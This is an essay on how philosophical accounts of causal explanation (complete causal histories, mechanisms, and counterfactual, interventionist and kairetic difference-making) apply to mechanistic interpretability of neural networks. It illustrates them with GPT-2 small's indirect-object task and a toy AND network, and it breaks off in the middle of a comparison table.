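# Difference-Making and Complete Causal Explanation of Neural Network Behaviour

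## Neural networks as causal systems, and the question of what explains their behaviour

A complete causal explanation of an event includes all of its causes or, in a looser sense, all of its relevant causes. An explanation by difference-makers includes only the factors on which the event depends. The choice between them matters in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks do by examining the computations inside them. A neural network is a program built from simple arithmetic operations, and its constants, called weights, come from training on data. Its engineers can list every operation, but they mostly can't tell from the list why the network behaves as it does.

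GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses sentences of this kind as a test called indirect object identification (IOI). Each sentence introduces two people, then names one of them again (the subject) as giving something to the other (the indirect object). The model has to predict the indirect object's name. Wang and colleagues filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time.

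A person could pass the test by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that occurs twice, and saying the one that remains. Whether GPT-2 small does anything similar depends on its internal computation. What explains why it answers "Mary"?

### From the sentence to the answer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vectors then pass through twelve layers in sequence. Any number or vector the network computes along the way is called an activation. Activations change from one text to the next, unlike the network's weights.

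The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each token's position. In the description of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the stream is simply the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Each layer makes two additions, as the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sets out:

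stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has twelve per layer, or 144 in all. A head moves information from some positions in the text to another, which is how information about "Mary" can reach the end of the sentence. The heads in a layer run independently, and the layer sums their outputs. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, passing that position's vector through a layer of units called neurons.

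At the last position the network converts the final state of the stream into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To get probabilities, it exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, so the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two logits:

P(Mary) / P(John) = exp(logit(Mary) − logit(John))

This logit difference is the usual measure for the IOI test. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. At that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, so about half of the probability goes to other tokens, even though the model almost never gives the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

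### The network as a causal model

A neural network can be described in the standard notation for causal models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one mechanism per variable. The mechanism F_X is a function that computes the value of X from the values of certain other variables, called the parents of X. Y is a parent of X if, in some setting of the remaining variables, changing Y changes X. In a network, the variables are the inputs and activations, and the mechanisms are the arithmetic operations fixed by the weights. A single pass contains no loops, so the inputs determine every other value.

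An intervention, written X ← x, replaces the mechanism F_X with a constant function that yields x, so X no longer depends on its parents. Every variable downstream of X keeps its own mechanism and responds to the new value.

A very small network shows how this works. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use one that computes the logical AND of two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It has three computed variables (the coefficients here are rounded):

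H1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

H2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

O = H1 + H2 − 1.8

The network outputs True if O is above zero and False otherwise. The top two rows of the table are Geiger and colleagues' worked example, and the other rows follow from the same equations.

| Input (x1, x2) | Intervention | H1 | H2 | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | none | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| (0, 1) | H1 ← 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.94 | 0.48 | True |
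| (0, 1) | H1 ← 0 | 0 | 0.94 | −0.86 | False |
| (0, 1) | H1 ← 0.60, its value on (1, 1) | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| (1, 1) | none | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| (1, 1) | H1 ← 0 | 0 | 1.28 | −0.52 | False |

Changing H1 does not change H2, because H1 is not one of H2's parents. On input (0, 1), setting H1 to 1.34 flips the answer, but H1 never takes that value on any of the four possible inputs. Setting H1 to 0 changes O but leaves the answer at False. On input (1, 1), setting H1 to 0 does flip the answer. So even with three variables, whether H1 matters depends on the input, the replacement value, and whether the thing to explain is the number −1.20 or the answer False.

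Researchers do the same with large networks. A component is any part that they can intervene on separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, a connection, or a feature (a pattern of activity that stands for some concept). An ablation, such as H1 ← 0, removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. Activation patching, such as H1 ← 0.60, replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, so it overlaps with the last kind of ablation. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone proposes is responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of attention heads for the IOI test.

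A high-level model is a small causal model, often an algorithm with a few named variables, proposed as a description of what the network computes. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a network that adds three numbers. The high-level model has a variable S for the sum of the first two. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. Setting S to 4 + 5 = 9 changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. If the network stores the sum of the first two numbers somewhere, the matching intervention on its activations should also produce 12.

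### Full access without an explanation

Anyone can write down the whole causal model of GPT-2 small, because the weights are public and a computer running the network has to compute every activation on the way to "Mary". In 2021 Geiger and colleagues called neural networks "completely closed and controlled systems", so unobserved causes, the usual obstacle to causal inference, are not a problem. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) add that researchers can measure and set a network's smallest variables exactly, which they cannot do with the weather, an economy or a brain. They write that, in an obvious sense, the low-level causal facts are already known.

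Geiger, Harding and Icard start their paper with brain science, where the situation is the opposite. Suppose scientists could record and alter a brain's activity as precisely as they liked while an animal performed a task. Could they then explain thought and behaviour? Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have replied that most of the work would still lie ahead. Researchers can already record and alter artificial networks this precisely, limited only by computing power. That limit rules out testing every combination of components, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone have about 2 × 10^43 subsets to ablate. But anyone can run any single experiment of this kind and get an exact answer.

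This is why the question of what an explanation must contain is easier to isolate in neural networks than in brains. Two people can agree on every fact about how GPT-2 small operates and still disagree about whether an account explains its behaviour, whereas neuroscientists who disagree about an explanation may simply need more data.

Few researchers accept the full list of a network's operations as the explanation of its behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, grant that a language model could in principle be written out as one giant mathematical function, but hold that this description would be useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a specific context. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the network's computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output,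 but do not want it as the final causal graph because it is large and hard to interpret. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, even with each attention head and each MLP treated as a single node.

These complaints concern what people can understand. Someone could reply that the full list does explain the answer "Mary", and that it is unreadable only because of its readers' limits. Anyone who rejects that reply must hold either that an explanation has to be intelligible to somebody, or that the list has another fault, such as mixing what matters to the answer with what does not.

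### What might count as the explanation

One candidate for what explains a network's behaviour is everything that causally contributes to it. The explanation of the answer "Mary" would then include every component that contributed to that answer, even those whose absence would have left it unchanged. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) comes close to this view. It defines the field's explanations as causal-mechanistic, meaning that they identify the causal processes behind a phenomenon from end to end. Including every contributor makes an explanation complete but long. Every layer adds to a stream that all later layers read, so we should expect nearly every component to have some effect on some logit.

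Another candidate explanation includes only what the behaviour depends on. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt a view of this kind from the philosopher James Woodward. On this view, explaining something means finding its difference-makers, which makes it possible to say what would have happened had things been different. An experiment by Wang and colleagues illustrates this by changing the input. When they added a sentence so that the indirect object's name also occurred twice ("Mary had a good day"), GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the figure was 0.4%. The answer therefore depends to some degree on which name the text repeats, and one can ask in the same way which heads it depends on. Such an explanation is short and identifies what to change to get a different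 answer. But a component can help produce an answer that does not depend on it, for example when a second component would have compensated for its absence.

The remaining candidate keeps the whole structure but describes it more coarsely. It merges many activations into a few variables, such as "the names so far" and "the name that occurs twice", and explains the behaviour by how those variables affect one another. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), interpretability researchers increasingly look for more abstract and coarse-grained decompositions of this kind. This candidate is easy to confuse with the previous one. Mueller and colleagues, for example, want higher-level causal graphs that keep only the most important components, have nodes people can interpret, or both. Keeping only the most important components means discarding the rest, whereas merging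 components into larger variables need not discard any.

Suppose a head adds one unit to each of the logits for "Mary" and "John". An account of everything that contributes to the output must include this head, but the preference for "Mary" over "John" does not depend on it. A coarse-grained account might represent the head only as part of a variable for "a name comes next".

### Stating what is to be explained

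The imaginary head also shows that a component's relevance depends on the explanandum, the thing to be explained. "Why did the model answer 'Mary'?" can mean why it answered "Mary" rather than "John", or why it answered with a name rather than some other word. The head is relevant to only one of these questions. Researchers choose between them, sometimes without noticing, when they choose what to measure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" does not register effects that merely make a name more likely, while the log-probability of "Mary" registers both kinds of effect.

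Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, made such contrasts explicit. They gave a larger version of GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which it completed with "barking", and scored each word of the prompt for its influence. Methods that explain only why the model chose "barking" tend to pick out the preceding word, "from", which does little more than require a verb in "-ing". The word "dog" stood out when the question was why the model chose "barking" and not "crying", and "stop" stood out when the alternative was "walking". Yin and Neubig also tested sentence pairs in which a known word determines the correct grammar, as "teenagers" requires "themselves" and not "herself". Contrastive scores identified that word more reliably overall than non-contrastive ones. These results show that one output can have several explanations, each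 correct for a different question. They do not show directly that different components of the model are responsible for the different contrasts, because the scores concern words in the input and most are estimated from gradients (the output's sensitivity to small changes).

In activation patching, the choice of the second input determines the contrast. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt locates those that track the language, and may not affect recall of the fact.

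The explanandum also includes the range of inputs. Wu and Barez distinguish explaining an ability, such as IOI in general, from explaining the model's answer to one prompt. Using a standard search method limited to 1,000 of GPT-2 small's connections, they found that a single circuit for the whole IOI dataset recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance, while circuits for individual sentences recovered less than 50% on average. They attribute the gap to the search method, whose scores for individual connections are noisy and ignore how connections combine, errors that averaging over many sentences reduces. The gap therefore does not prove that the model uses larger or messier mechanisms for single sentences. In one case the method failed on a sentence, but small circuits it found from paraphrases recovered the model's performance on the original.

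## What a complete causal explanation would contain

If every contributor to GPT-2 small's answer "Mary" belongs in the explanation of that answer, then the explanation improves as it includes more of them, and the best possible explanation would include them all. Philosophers developed versions of this standard for car crashes, Geiger counters and nerve cells, where nobody could come close to meeting it.

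### Explanation as information about causes

David Lewis writes in *Causal Explanation* that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history." In his example, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car together cause a crash, which depends on each of them. Each also has its own causes, which are causes of the crash too, going back to the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Lewis counts anything connected to the effect by a chain of dependence as a cause, however long the chain.

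Lewis calls the whole truth about an event's causal history the whole explanation. Nobody could know or convey that much, but other things being equal, an explanation is better the more correct information it provides about that history. The information can name causes, but it can also be abstract (the process involved negative feedback) or negative (no plot was behind the death). A theory can also provide information by implying it, even if nobody draws the inference.

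In *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, Peter Railton (1981) calls the complete account an "ideal explanatory text". For an event with non-random causes, the text would cover every cause and every link between causes, derive the links from laws of nature and describe the mechanisms in full. It would do this at all levels of analysis, describing processes on both large and small scales. If time is continuous, the text would be infinitely long.

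Real explanations convey parts of the text. Someone who says that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock next to it contains uranium reveals one central feature but leaves out radioactive decay and how the counter works. The more uncertainty a statement removes about what the text contains, the more explanatory information it carries. Railton thinks scientists want to be able to produce any part of such a text, not to write out the whole thing.

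The text also includes facts about what would have happened under other starting conditions. Railton considers a gas whose molecules all obey deterministic laws. A complete history of the molecules would explain the gas's present state, but statistical mechanics also shows that a wide range of other starting arrangements would have led to much the same large-scale result. Railton treats this as a fact about the causal process, so it belongs in the text.

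Lewis and Railton both hold that added detail improves an explanation. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, defends the weaker claim that it does not make an explanation worse. He is responding to Hilary Putnam's example of a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam held that the shapes and sizes explain this and the molecules do not, because different molecules would have given the same result as long as the shapes and sizes stayed the same.

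Sober points out that one could say the same about the peg's colour, but colour is causally irrelevant here, whereas the molecules make up the dimensions that Putnam cites. The molecular story may give a listener too much detail, but it is still an explanation. The detail can also be useful. If cigarettes contain one of two carcinogens, "smoking causes cancer" leaves out the possibility that one of them is more dangerous, or causes tumours that need different treatment. Sober calls the choice between the two accounts a matter of taste, and suggests that an ideally complete explanation might include the large-scale story, the small-scale story and how they connect.

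### Mechanisms, sketches and the nerve impulse

A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system and the activities of each part, and shows how their organisation produces the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes this as an approach that philosophers developed mainly for the life sciences.

Carl Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* places mechanistic explanations on a continuum of completeness. At one end, a mechanism sketch identifies some of the parts and activities but leaves gaps. What Craver calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" and "represent", can hide these gaps because they name a job without explaining how it is done. At the other end, an ideally complete description includes every part, property, activity and feature of organisation that is relevant to any aspect of the behaviour.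 Craver compares it to Railton's ideal text.

His main example is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. During an impulse, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane rises from about −60 or −70 millivolts to about +35 and then falls back, as sodium and potassium ions cross the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley studied the squid's giant axon, an unusually thick nerve fibre, and described the total current I across the membrane like this:

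I = C_M·dV/dt + G_K·n⁴·(V − V_K) + G_Na·m³·h·(V − V_Na) + G_l·(V − V_l)

V is the voltage, measured from its resting value, and C_M is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The last three terms are the currents of potassium, sodium and other ions. Each G is the membrane's maximum conductance for the ions in that term, and each bracket is the difference between the voltage and the value at which that current would stop. The variables n, m and h change with voltage and time, and determine how much of the maximum conductance is available.

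The equation accounts for the shape, threshold and speed of the impulse, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that it was only a description. They had chosen n, m and h to fit measured curves, and wrote that equations of a very different form could probably have done as well. They had in mind a mechanism in which three molecules have to move before sodium can pass, and a fourth can block it. In this mechanism, m³h is the probability that all three have moved and the fourth is not blocking. But they said the equations' success was no evidence for it. Later researchers found that the ions pass through membrane proteins, called channels, which open and close. Craver concludes that the equation alone did not explain why the membrane's permeability changes, but that it gave a partial explanation, or sketch, when combined with what physiologists already knew about membranes and ions.

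Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, find the same kind of gap in much research on neural networks. Many studies use ablation or activation patching to locate a neuron or circuit that affects a behaviour, and treat the location as the explanation. They don't specify what the neuron does or how the circuit's parts work in sequence. Vilas and colleagues warn that, in research on factual recall, finding that the middle MLP layers of a GPT model carry factual information did not mean that changing those layers would edit the facts effectively. They consider Wang and colleagues' analysis of indirect object identification a good example because it breaks the circuit into parts with specific activities.

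Interpretability researchers can inspect every operation in a neural network but usually lack a compact description of the network. Hodgkin and Huxley were in the opposite position, with a compact equation but no access to the molecules.

### Does more detail always help?

If the ideal is a complete description, every added detail seems to bring an explanation closer to it. Critics argue that mechanists have to accept this, and that it conflicts with how scientists explain things, since they routinely leave details out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of these critics think that omitting detail can even improve an explanation.

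Craver denies that he thinks more detail is always better, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. He had already called ideally complete descriptions "utterly unilluminating to human beings" in his discussion of Hodgkin and Huxley. He and the philosopher David Kaplan gave a fuller reply in 2020. *Compare and Contrast* (Kohár and Krickel 2020) summarises their view as saying that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the phenomenon, which has to be stated as a contrast. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver 2023) restates the position that a model must reveal some details of the mechanism to explain how a system works, but need not give all of them and isn't better just for giving more. It takes its test of relevance from Woodward, for whom, roughly,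 a factor is relevant if intervening on it would change the thing to be explained.

Lewis had already used contrasts to narrow down what counts as an answer to a why-question. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also liked places with good friends and good philosophy, and this was part of the causal history of the trip. But it would also have been part of the history of a trip to any of the other places, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne instead. The chapter *Explanation's Many Contrasts* calls the alternatives that did not happen "foils", and suggests that even a plain question, such as why Adam ate the apple, can take a contrastive form.

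Like Lewis's taste in company, the imaginary head that adds one unit to the logits of both "Mary" and "John" would have been part of the causal history either way. On Craver and Kaplan's reply, a mechanist can leave the head out and still explain the preference just as completely.

Kohár and Krickel argue that the reply has to change to avoid three problems, which they call Odd Ontology, Multiplication of Mechanisms and Ontic Completeness. They think even the modified version faces two challenges. The first is that it is unclear how a mechanist should determine relevance when the explanandum is a contrast. The second is what they call the "vertical" objection, that more details are still better. They offer answers to both.

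Neural networks illustrate why the vertical direction might be a problem. Restricting an explanation to relevant components limits how many attention heads it mentions, but it doesn't obviously limit how far into each head it goes. If a head matters to whether the network outputs "Mary" rather than "John", then presumably so do some of the numbers inside the head, the multiplications that produce those numbers and the transistors that carry out the multiplications. All of these seem to pass the test of relevance.

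Franklin-Hall made a related complaint in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, before Craver and Kaplan replied. She compares the textbook account of how a neuron passes on a signal with an atom-by-atom model of the same neuron. The atomic model describes real parts and real causal connections all the way from input to output, but she considers it a flawed explanation and calls the flaw a "zooming error". Another of her flawed models, which is also entirely true, divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have no principle that rules out either model. Her evidence that the models are flawed is that scientists don't explain neurons in these ways, but someone like Sober could attribute that to scientists' interests.

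### Three meanings of "complete"

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "complete". It can mean that an explanation includes every cause, as Lewis and Railton have in mind, or every relevant cause, as Craver asks. It can also mean that the explanation follows an unbroken path from input to output, which matches the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of mechanists who look for the steps between the two.

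The small network that computes the logical AND of two inputs can show the difference. Suppose H1 and H2 work as before, and the network has one extra unit, H3, with a very small effect:

H3 = 0.02·x1

O = H1 + H2 + H3 − 1.8

On the input (1, 1), H1 is 0.60, H2 is 1.28 and H3 is 0.02. O is therefore 0.10, which is above zero, so the answer is True. Setting H1 to 0 lowers O to −0.50, and setting H2 to 0 lowers it to −1.18, so either change flips the answer to False. Setting H3 to 0 lowers O only to 0.08, so the answer stays True.

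| Meaning of "complete" | What explains the answer True on input (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| Every cause of the output | x1, x2, H1, H2, H3, O |
| Every cause relevant to True rather than False | x1, x2, H1, H2, O |
| An unbroken path from input to output | x1, H1, O, or equally x1, H3, O |

A causal account can be continuous and still include something irrelevant or miss something essential. The path through H3 has no gaps, but H3 makes no difference to the answer. The path through H1 also has no gaps, but it leaves out H2, without which the answer would be False. A continuous account can also be uninformative. Dividing GPT-2 small into four blocks of three layers, each passing its results to the next, gives an unbroken path from prompt to answer but explains almost nothing about why the answer is "Mary". Requiring every path instead of just one would bring back the full list of causes in the small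 network.

Which causes are relevant depends on what is being explained. If the question is why O is 0.10 rather than 0.08, H3 is relevant after all, and if the question is why O has its exact value, every cause is relevant. Craver's ideal description, which includes whatever is relevant to every aspect of a behaviour, will therefore end up close to a list of all its causes.

An explanation that cites every cause still needs a limit on how far back those causes go. GPT-2 small has the weights it has because of its training, so the training texts, and the people who wrote them, are part of the causal history of "Mary". Siegel and Craver distinguish etiological explanation, which describes what led up to something, from constitutive explanation, which describes the parts at work in it now. An etiological explanation of the kidney describes how it came to regulate the concentration of the blood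 through evolution and development, while a constitutive one describes how the organised activity of its parts does so. Interpretability researchers mostly ask constitutive questions, for which "every cause" means every cause between the prompt and the answer.

### The forward pass as an explanation

A forward pass is a single run of a network from prompt to output. A record of all its activations, together with the weights, includes every cause between the prompt and the output, down to each multiplication, so it needs no filler terms. Nobody can yet give such a complete account of a nerve impulse.

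Millière and Buckner consider a full mathematical description useless on its own for explaining behaviour in specific contexts. They connect this to what they call the Re-description Fallacy, which people commit when they describe what a language model does as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication and take this to settle questions about the model's mechanisms. The charge clearly applies to "it just predicts the next token", which is like saying a sleeping pill works because of its "dormitive virtue", Siegel and Craver's example of an explanation that only repeats what it should explain. But the charge doesn't fit a description of the forward pass very well, because that description shows everything inside the system, while a redescription of behaviour leaves the inside as a black box. If a description of the forward pass fails as an explanation, it must be for another reason.

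Perhaps the forward pass would explain "Mary" perfectly well to a reader with enough memory and patience. Lewis lists several ways an act of explaining can go wrong even though the information is correct. For example, the recipient may get more than he can handle, or may be unable to separate the part he wants from the rest. These faults in delivery can arise with any large body of information, and Lewis says they would apply just as well to the rail and tram network of Melbourne. Craver similarly attributes the problem to our limited ability to store details and keep track of interactions.

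Others would blame the explanation. According to Sober, Putnam denied that the quality of an explanation is subjective. He thought more general explanations were better, and quoted with approval the idea that a good explanation survives small changes in its assumptions. The forward pass does badly by that standard, because replacing "store" with "school" in the sentence about Mary and John changes a great many activations, though we would expect the answer to stay the same. Sober responds that science values depth as well as generality and has no objective rule for ranking them. A different objection follows from Craver's own account, which holds that whether information is relevant in a given context is an objective fact. A list that mixes relevant and irrelevant activations without marking which is which omits that fact.

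A record of activations does not show what would happen under interventions. In the small network, the activations on input (1, 1) are 0.60, 1.28, 0.02 and 0.10. No one could tell from these numbers alone that removing H1 would flip the answer and removing H3 would not. The equations, which include the weights, determine the result of every intervention. Lewis allows an account to explain by what it implies, and the weights and activations together imply everything about what the answer depends on, so a reader without limits could work all of it out.

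Even that reader would have to select from the forward pass, though. The forward pass is the same whether someone asks why the model answered "Mary" rather than "John" or why it answered "Mary" rather than "the". The correct answers to those questions differ, so the forward pass can't be the answer to both. Lewis could reply that it contains both answers, and that someone who asks a contrastive question is requesting one part of the whole. The disagreement is over whether an explanation only has to contain the relevant information or has to single it out. If containing it is enough, the forward pass with its weights is a complete explanation, though people find it unreadable. Otherwise, the forward pass is the material from which someone could work out an explanation.

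The choice between an account of explanation built on Railton's ideal text and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's account may matter less in practice than it seems. For van Fraassen, a question consists of a topic, a set of alternatives and a relation of relevance. Accepted science limits what can count as relevant, and the questioner's interests narrow it further. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, argue that supporters of either account would reject the same questions, give the same explanations and rate them in the same way. They would disagree only about what makes relevance objective.

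Both sides still need to say what relevance is. Siegel and Craver take their test from Woodward's theory of interventions, while Michael Strevens starts from all the causes and removes whatever isn't needed for the result.

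## Three definitions of a difference-maker

A difference-maker, in the loosest sense, is a factor on which a result depends. Philosophers have defined this dependence in three main ways. On the first account, a result depends on a factor if the result would not have occurred without the factor. On the second, it depends on a factor if someone could change the result by changing the factor. On the third, it depends on a factor if a description of the causes no longer guarantees the result once the factor is removed from the description. The three definitions agree in simple cases but disagree when two causes would each have been enough alone to produce the result.

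### Counterfactual dependence

C made a difference to E if both occurred and E would not have occurred without C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* quotes Lewis's description of a cause as "something that makes a difference", meaning a difference from what would have happened without it. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, calls this definition the simple counterfactual account and notes that Lewis went far beyond it.

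To apply the definition, we imagine a situation as close as possible to the actual one, except that C does not occur, and ask whether E still occurs. With a neural network, a researcher can instead intervene on a component and observe the result.

But "without C" doesn't specify which value should replace C's actual value. In the small AND network on input (1, 1), the answer depends on H1 if the alternative is 0, but not if it is 0.94, the value of H1 on input (1, 0).

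### Woodward's interventionism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, theories like James Woodward's rest on the idea that changing a cause in the right way should change its effect. In Woodward's version, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change the value of E or the probabilities of its values. The intervention must affect E only through C, as in a well-run randomised experiment. Interventions on a network's activations meet this condition automatically because they leave every other mechanism unchanged.

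Woodward's definition of a direct cause also lets an experimenter first fix the other variables at any values. C is a cause of E if changing C changes E under at least one such setting. This makes the definition broad. For example, H3, the extra unit in the AND network, adds at most 0.02 to the output, and removing it doesn't change the answer on any of the four inputs. But if H1 and H2 are fixed so that they sum to 1.79, the output O is 0.01 with H3 at 0.02 and −0.01 with H3 at 0. The answer flips, so H3 is a cause of the answer, even though H1 and H2 never sum to 1.79 on any input.

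This makes some sense because Woodward's definition relates variables, as in "smoking causes lung cancer". It describes how a system is connected, and a connection can exist even if it didn't matter on a given occasion. The survey *Metaphysics of Causation* concludes that no theory completely reduces causation to something else, but that some theories distinguish useful concepts, including contributing causes and actual causes. H3 contributes to the answer in the sense that there is a route by which it can influence the answer. Definitions of actual causation, such as Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's, limit the values an experimenter may choose for the other variables.

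An interventionist explanation must derive E from a true generalisation E = f(C) and the actual value of C. It must also show how E would change if C had a different value, which Woodward calls answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Coulomb's law and the charge on a long straight wire explain the strength of the electric field around it. The same law gives the field that would exist if someone twisted the wire into a loop. The explanation omits the wire's colour because repainting the wire would not change the field. Similarly, birth control pills don't explain why a man who takes them doesn't become pregnant, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

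In the AND network without H3, the equation for O gives True on input (1, 1), but would give False if H1 fell below 0.52 while H2 stayed the same.

Generalisations differ in how wide a range of changes they hold under, which Woodward calls their invariance. Hooke's law, F = −kX, gives the force a spring exerts when stretched by a distance X, but it fails if someone stretches the spring until it breaks. The law of gravitation holds over a far wider range. A network's own equations hold under every intervention on its activations, but shorter summaries of its behaviour usually don't. "Give the name that occurs only once" fits GPT-2 small on ordinary IOI sentences, but it gives no answer for Wang and colleagues' sentences that repeat both names. The model still usually preferred the correct name in those sentences, so it was also relying on something else.

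### Strevens's kairetic account

Michael Strevens identifies difference-makers by testing descriptions. He calls his account kairetic, after the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point. In *Depth*, Strevens (2011) argues that a good explanation leaves out details that affect how something happens but not whether it happens.

The procedure starts with a set of true statements that together entail that the event occurs. It then removes every statement the entailment doesn't need and weakens the others as far as possible without losing the entailment. The remaining statements describe the difference-makers.

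The usual example is a shattered window. In *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth* (Hall, 2012), the window shatters when Suzy throws a rock at it. Suppose this kind of window always breaks when a rock of more than 100 grams hits it at more than 10 metres per second (these figures are invented).

| Statement in the full description | Do the others entail the shattering without it? | What remains |
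|---|---|---|
| The rock was red | Yes | Nothing |
| The rock weighed 300 grams | No, it might have weighed 2 grams | It weighed more than 100 grams |
| Suzy threw it fast enough to reach the pane at 15 metres per second | No, it might have been too slow | Fast enough to reach the pane at more than 10 metres per second |
| Nothing stopped the rock on its way | No | The whole statement |
| Panes of this kind break under such impacts | No | The whole statement |

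The explanation leaves out the rock's colour. It keeps the rock's mass, but only as a range, so the exact figure of 300 grams made no difference. It also includes an absence, the fact that nothing got in the way.

Strevens adapted this method from the philosopher John Mackie, who held that a cause is a non-redundant part of some set of true conditions that together suffice for the effect. Mackie's version allowed removing whole conditions but did not officially allow weakening them. Strevens also requires the entailment to be causal, meaning that each step in deriving the event must correspond to a step in the process that produced it.

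He shows why with a story about a sultan who has horns sounded at the same moment on both sides of the Bosphorus. The soldiers on the Asian side assemble when they hear their own horn, and they can't hear the European one. Anyone who knows the routine can still soundly infer from the European horn that the Asian soldiers will assemble, even though no causal process connects that horn to them. Similarly, an activation that always accompanies a network's answer could predict the answer without helping to produce it.

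For a network, the forward pass and the weights already provide a starting description. Together they entail the answer "Mary", and each step of the derivation is a step of the computation. Strevens's procedure would then select the difference-makers, which the forward pass alone does not identify.

### Removing a part and removing a premise

An ablation removes a component from a system to test whether the system's behaviour changes. Strevens leaves the system as it is, removes a premise from a description, and asks whether the other premises still entail the result. "Its removal changes the behaviour" is therefore a misleading summary of Strevens's test, though it is a fair summary of what an ablation tests.

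His own example is a cannonball that a prince throws at a jar. Deleting gravity from the description leaves its strength open rather than setting it to zero, which allows for gravity so strong that the ball crashes to the ground before it reaches the jar. The description no longer entails that the jar breaks, so gravity was a difference-maker. An experimenter who could switch gravity off might conclude that it didn't matter, because a ball thrown from close range would presumably still hit the jar.

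In a network, setting H3 to 0 on input (1, 1) shows only what happens at 0, whereas Strevens's test covers every value H3 could have. A researcher can delete the premise "H3 is 0.02" only if the remaining premises entail True for all of those values. If −5 is one of them, the entailment fails, and the premise can only be weakened to "H3 is above −0.08". But H3 is 0.02 times an input that is always 0 or 1. If the description includes that fact, H3 can only be 0 or 0.02, the answer is True either way, and the premise can be deleted. So Strevens's test also involves a choice about which values count as possible.

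Strevens points out another difference from the counterfactual test, in which we imagine the world without C but keep everything else, including any backup. His test removes C from a description, which may already omit the backup. Woodward's experimenter can also eliminate a backup by switching it off. Strevens requires every premise to be true, so we can leave the backup out of the description but can't assume it was off.

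Andreas and Günther (2021), in *Difference-Making Causation*, combine these ideas by removing information, as Strevens does, and then asking a counterfactual question about what is left. On their analysis, C causes E if there is a causal model that leaves open whether C and E occur and in which C makes a difference to E.

### Two switches

Suppose that E is on whenever A or B is on, and that both are on.

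| Account | Test | Does A make a difference to E? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual dependence | Turn A off and leave B on: E stays on | No |
| Woodward's interventionism | Hold B off and change A: E changes | Yes |
| Strevens's account | Start from "A is on" and omit B: E follows, but not once "A is on" goes too | Yes, unless A and B work alike, in which case only "one of them is on" remains |

The same verdicts apply to B, because the case is symmetrical. Now suppose that E is on only when A and B are both on, and that both are on.

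| Account | Test | Does A make a difference to E? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual dependence | Turn A off and leave B on: E goes off | Yes |
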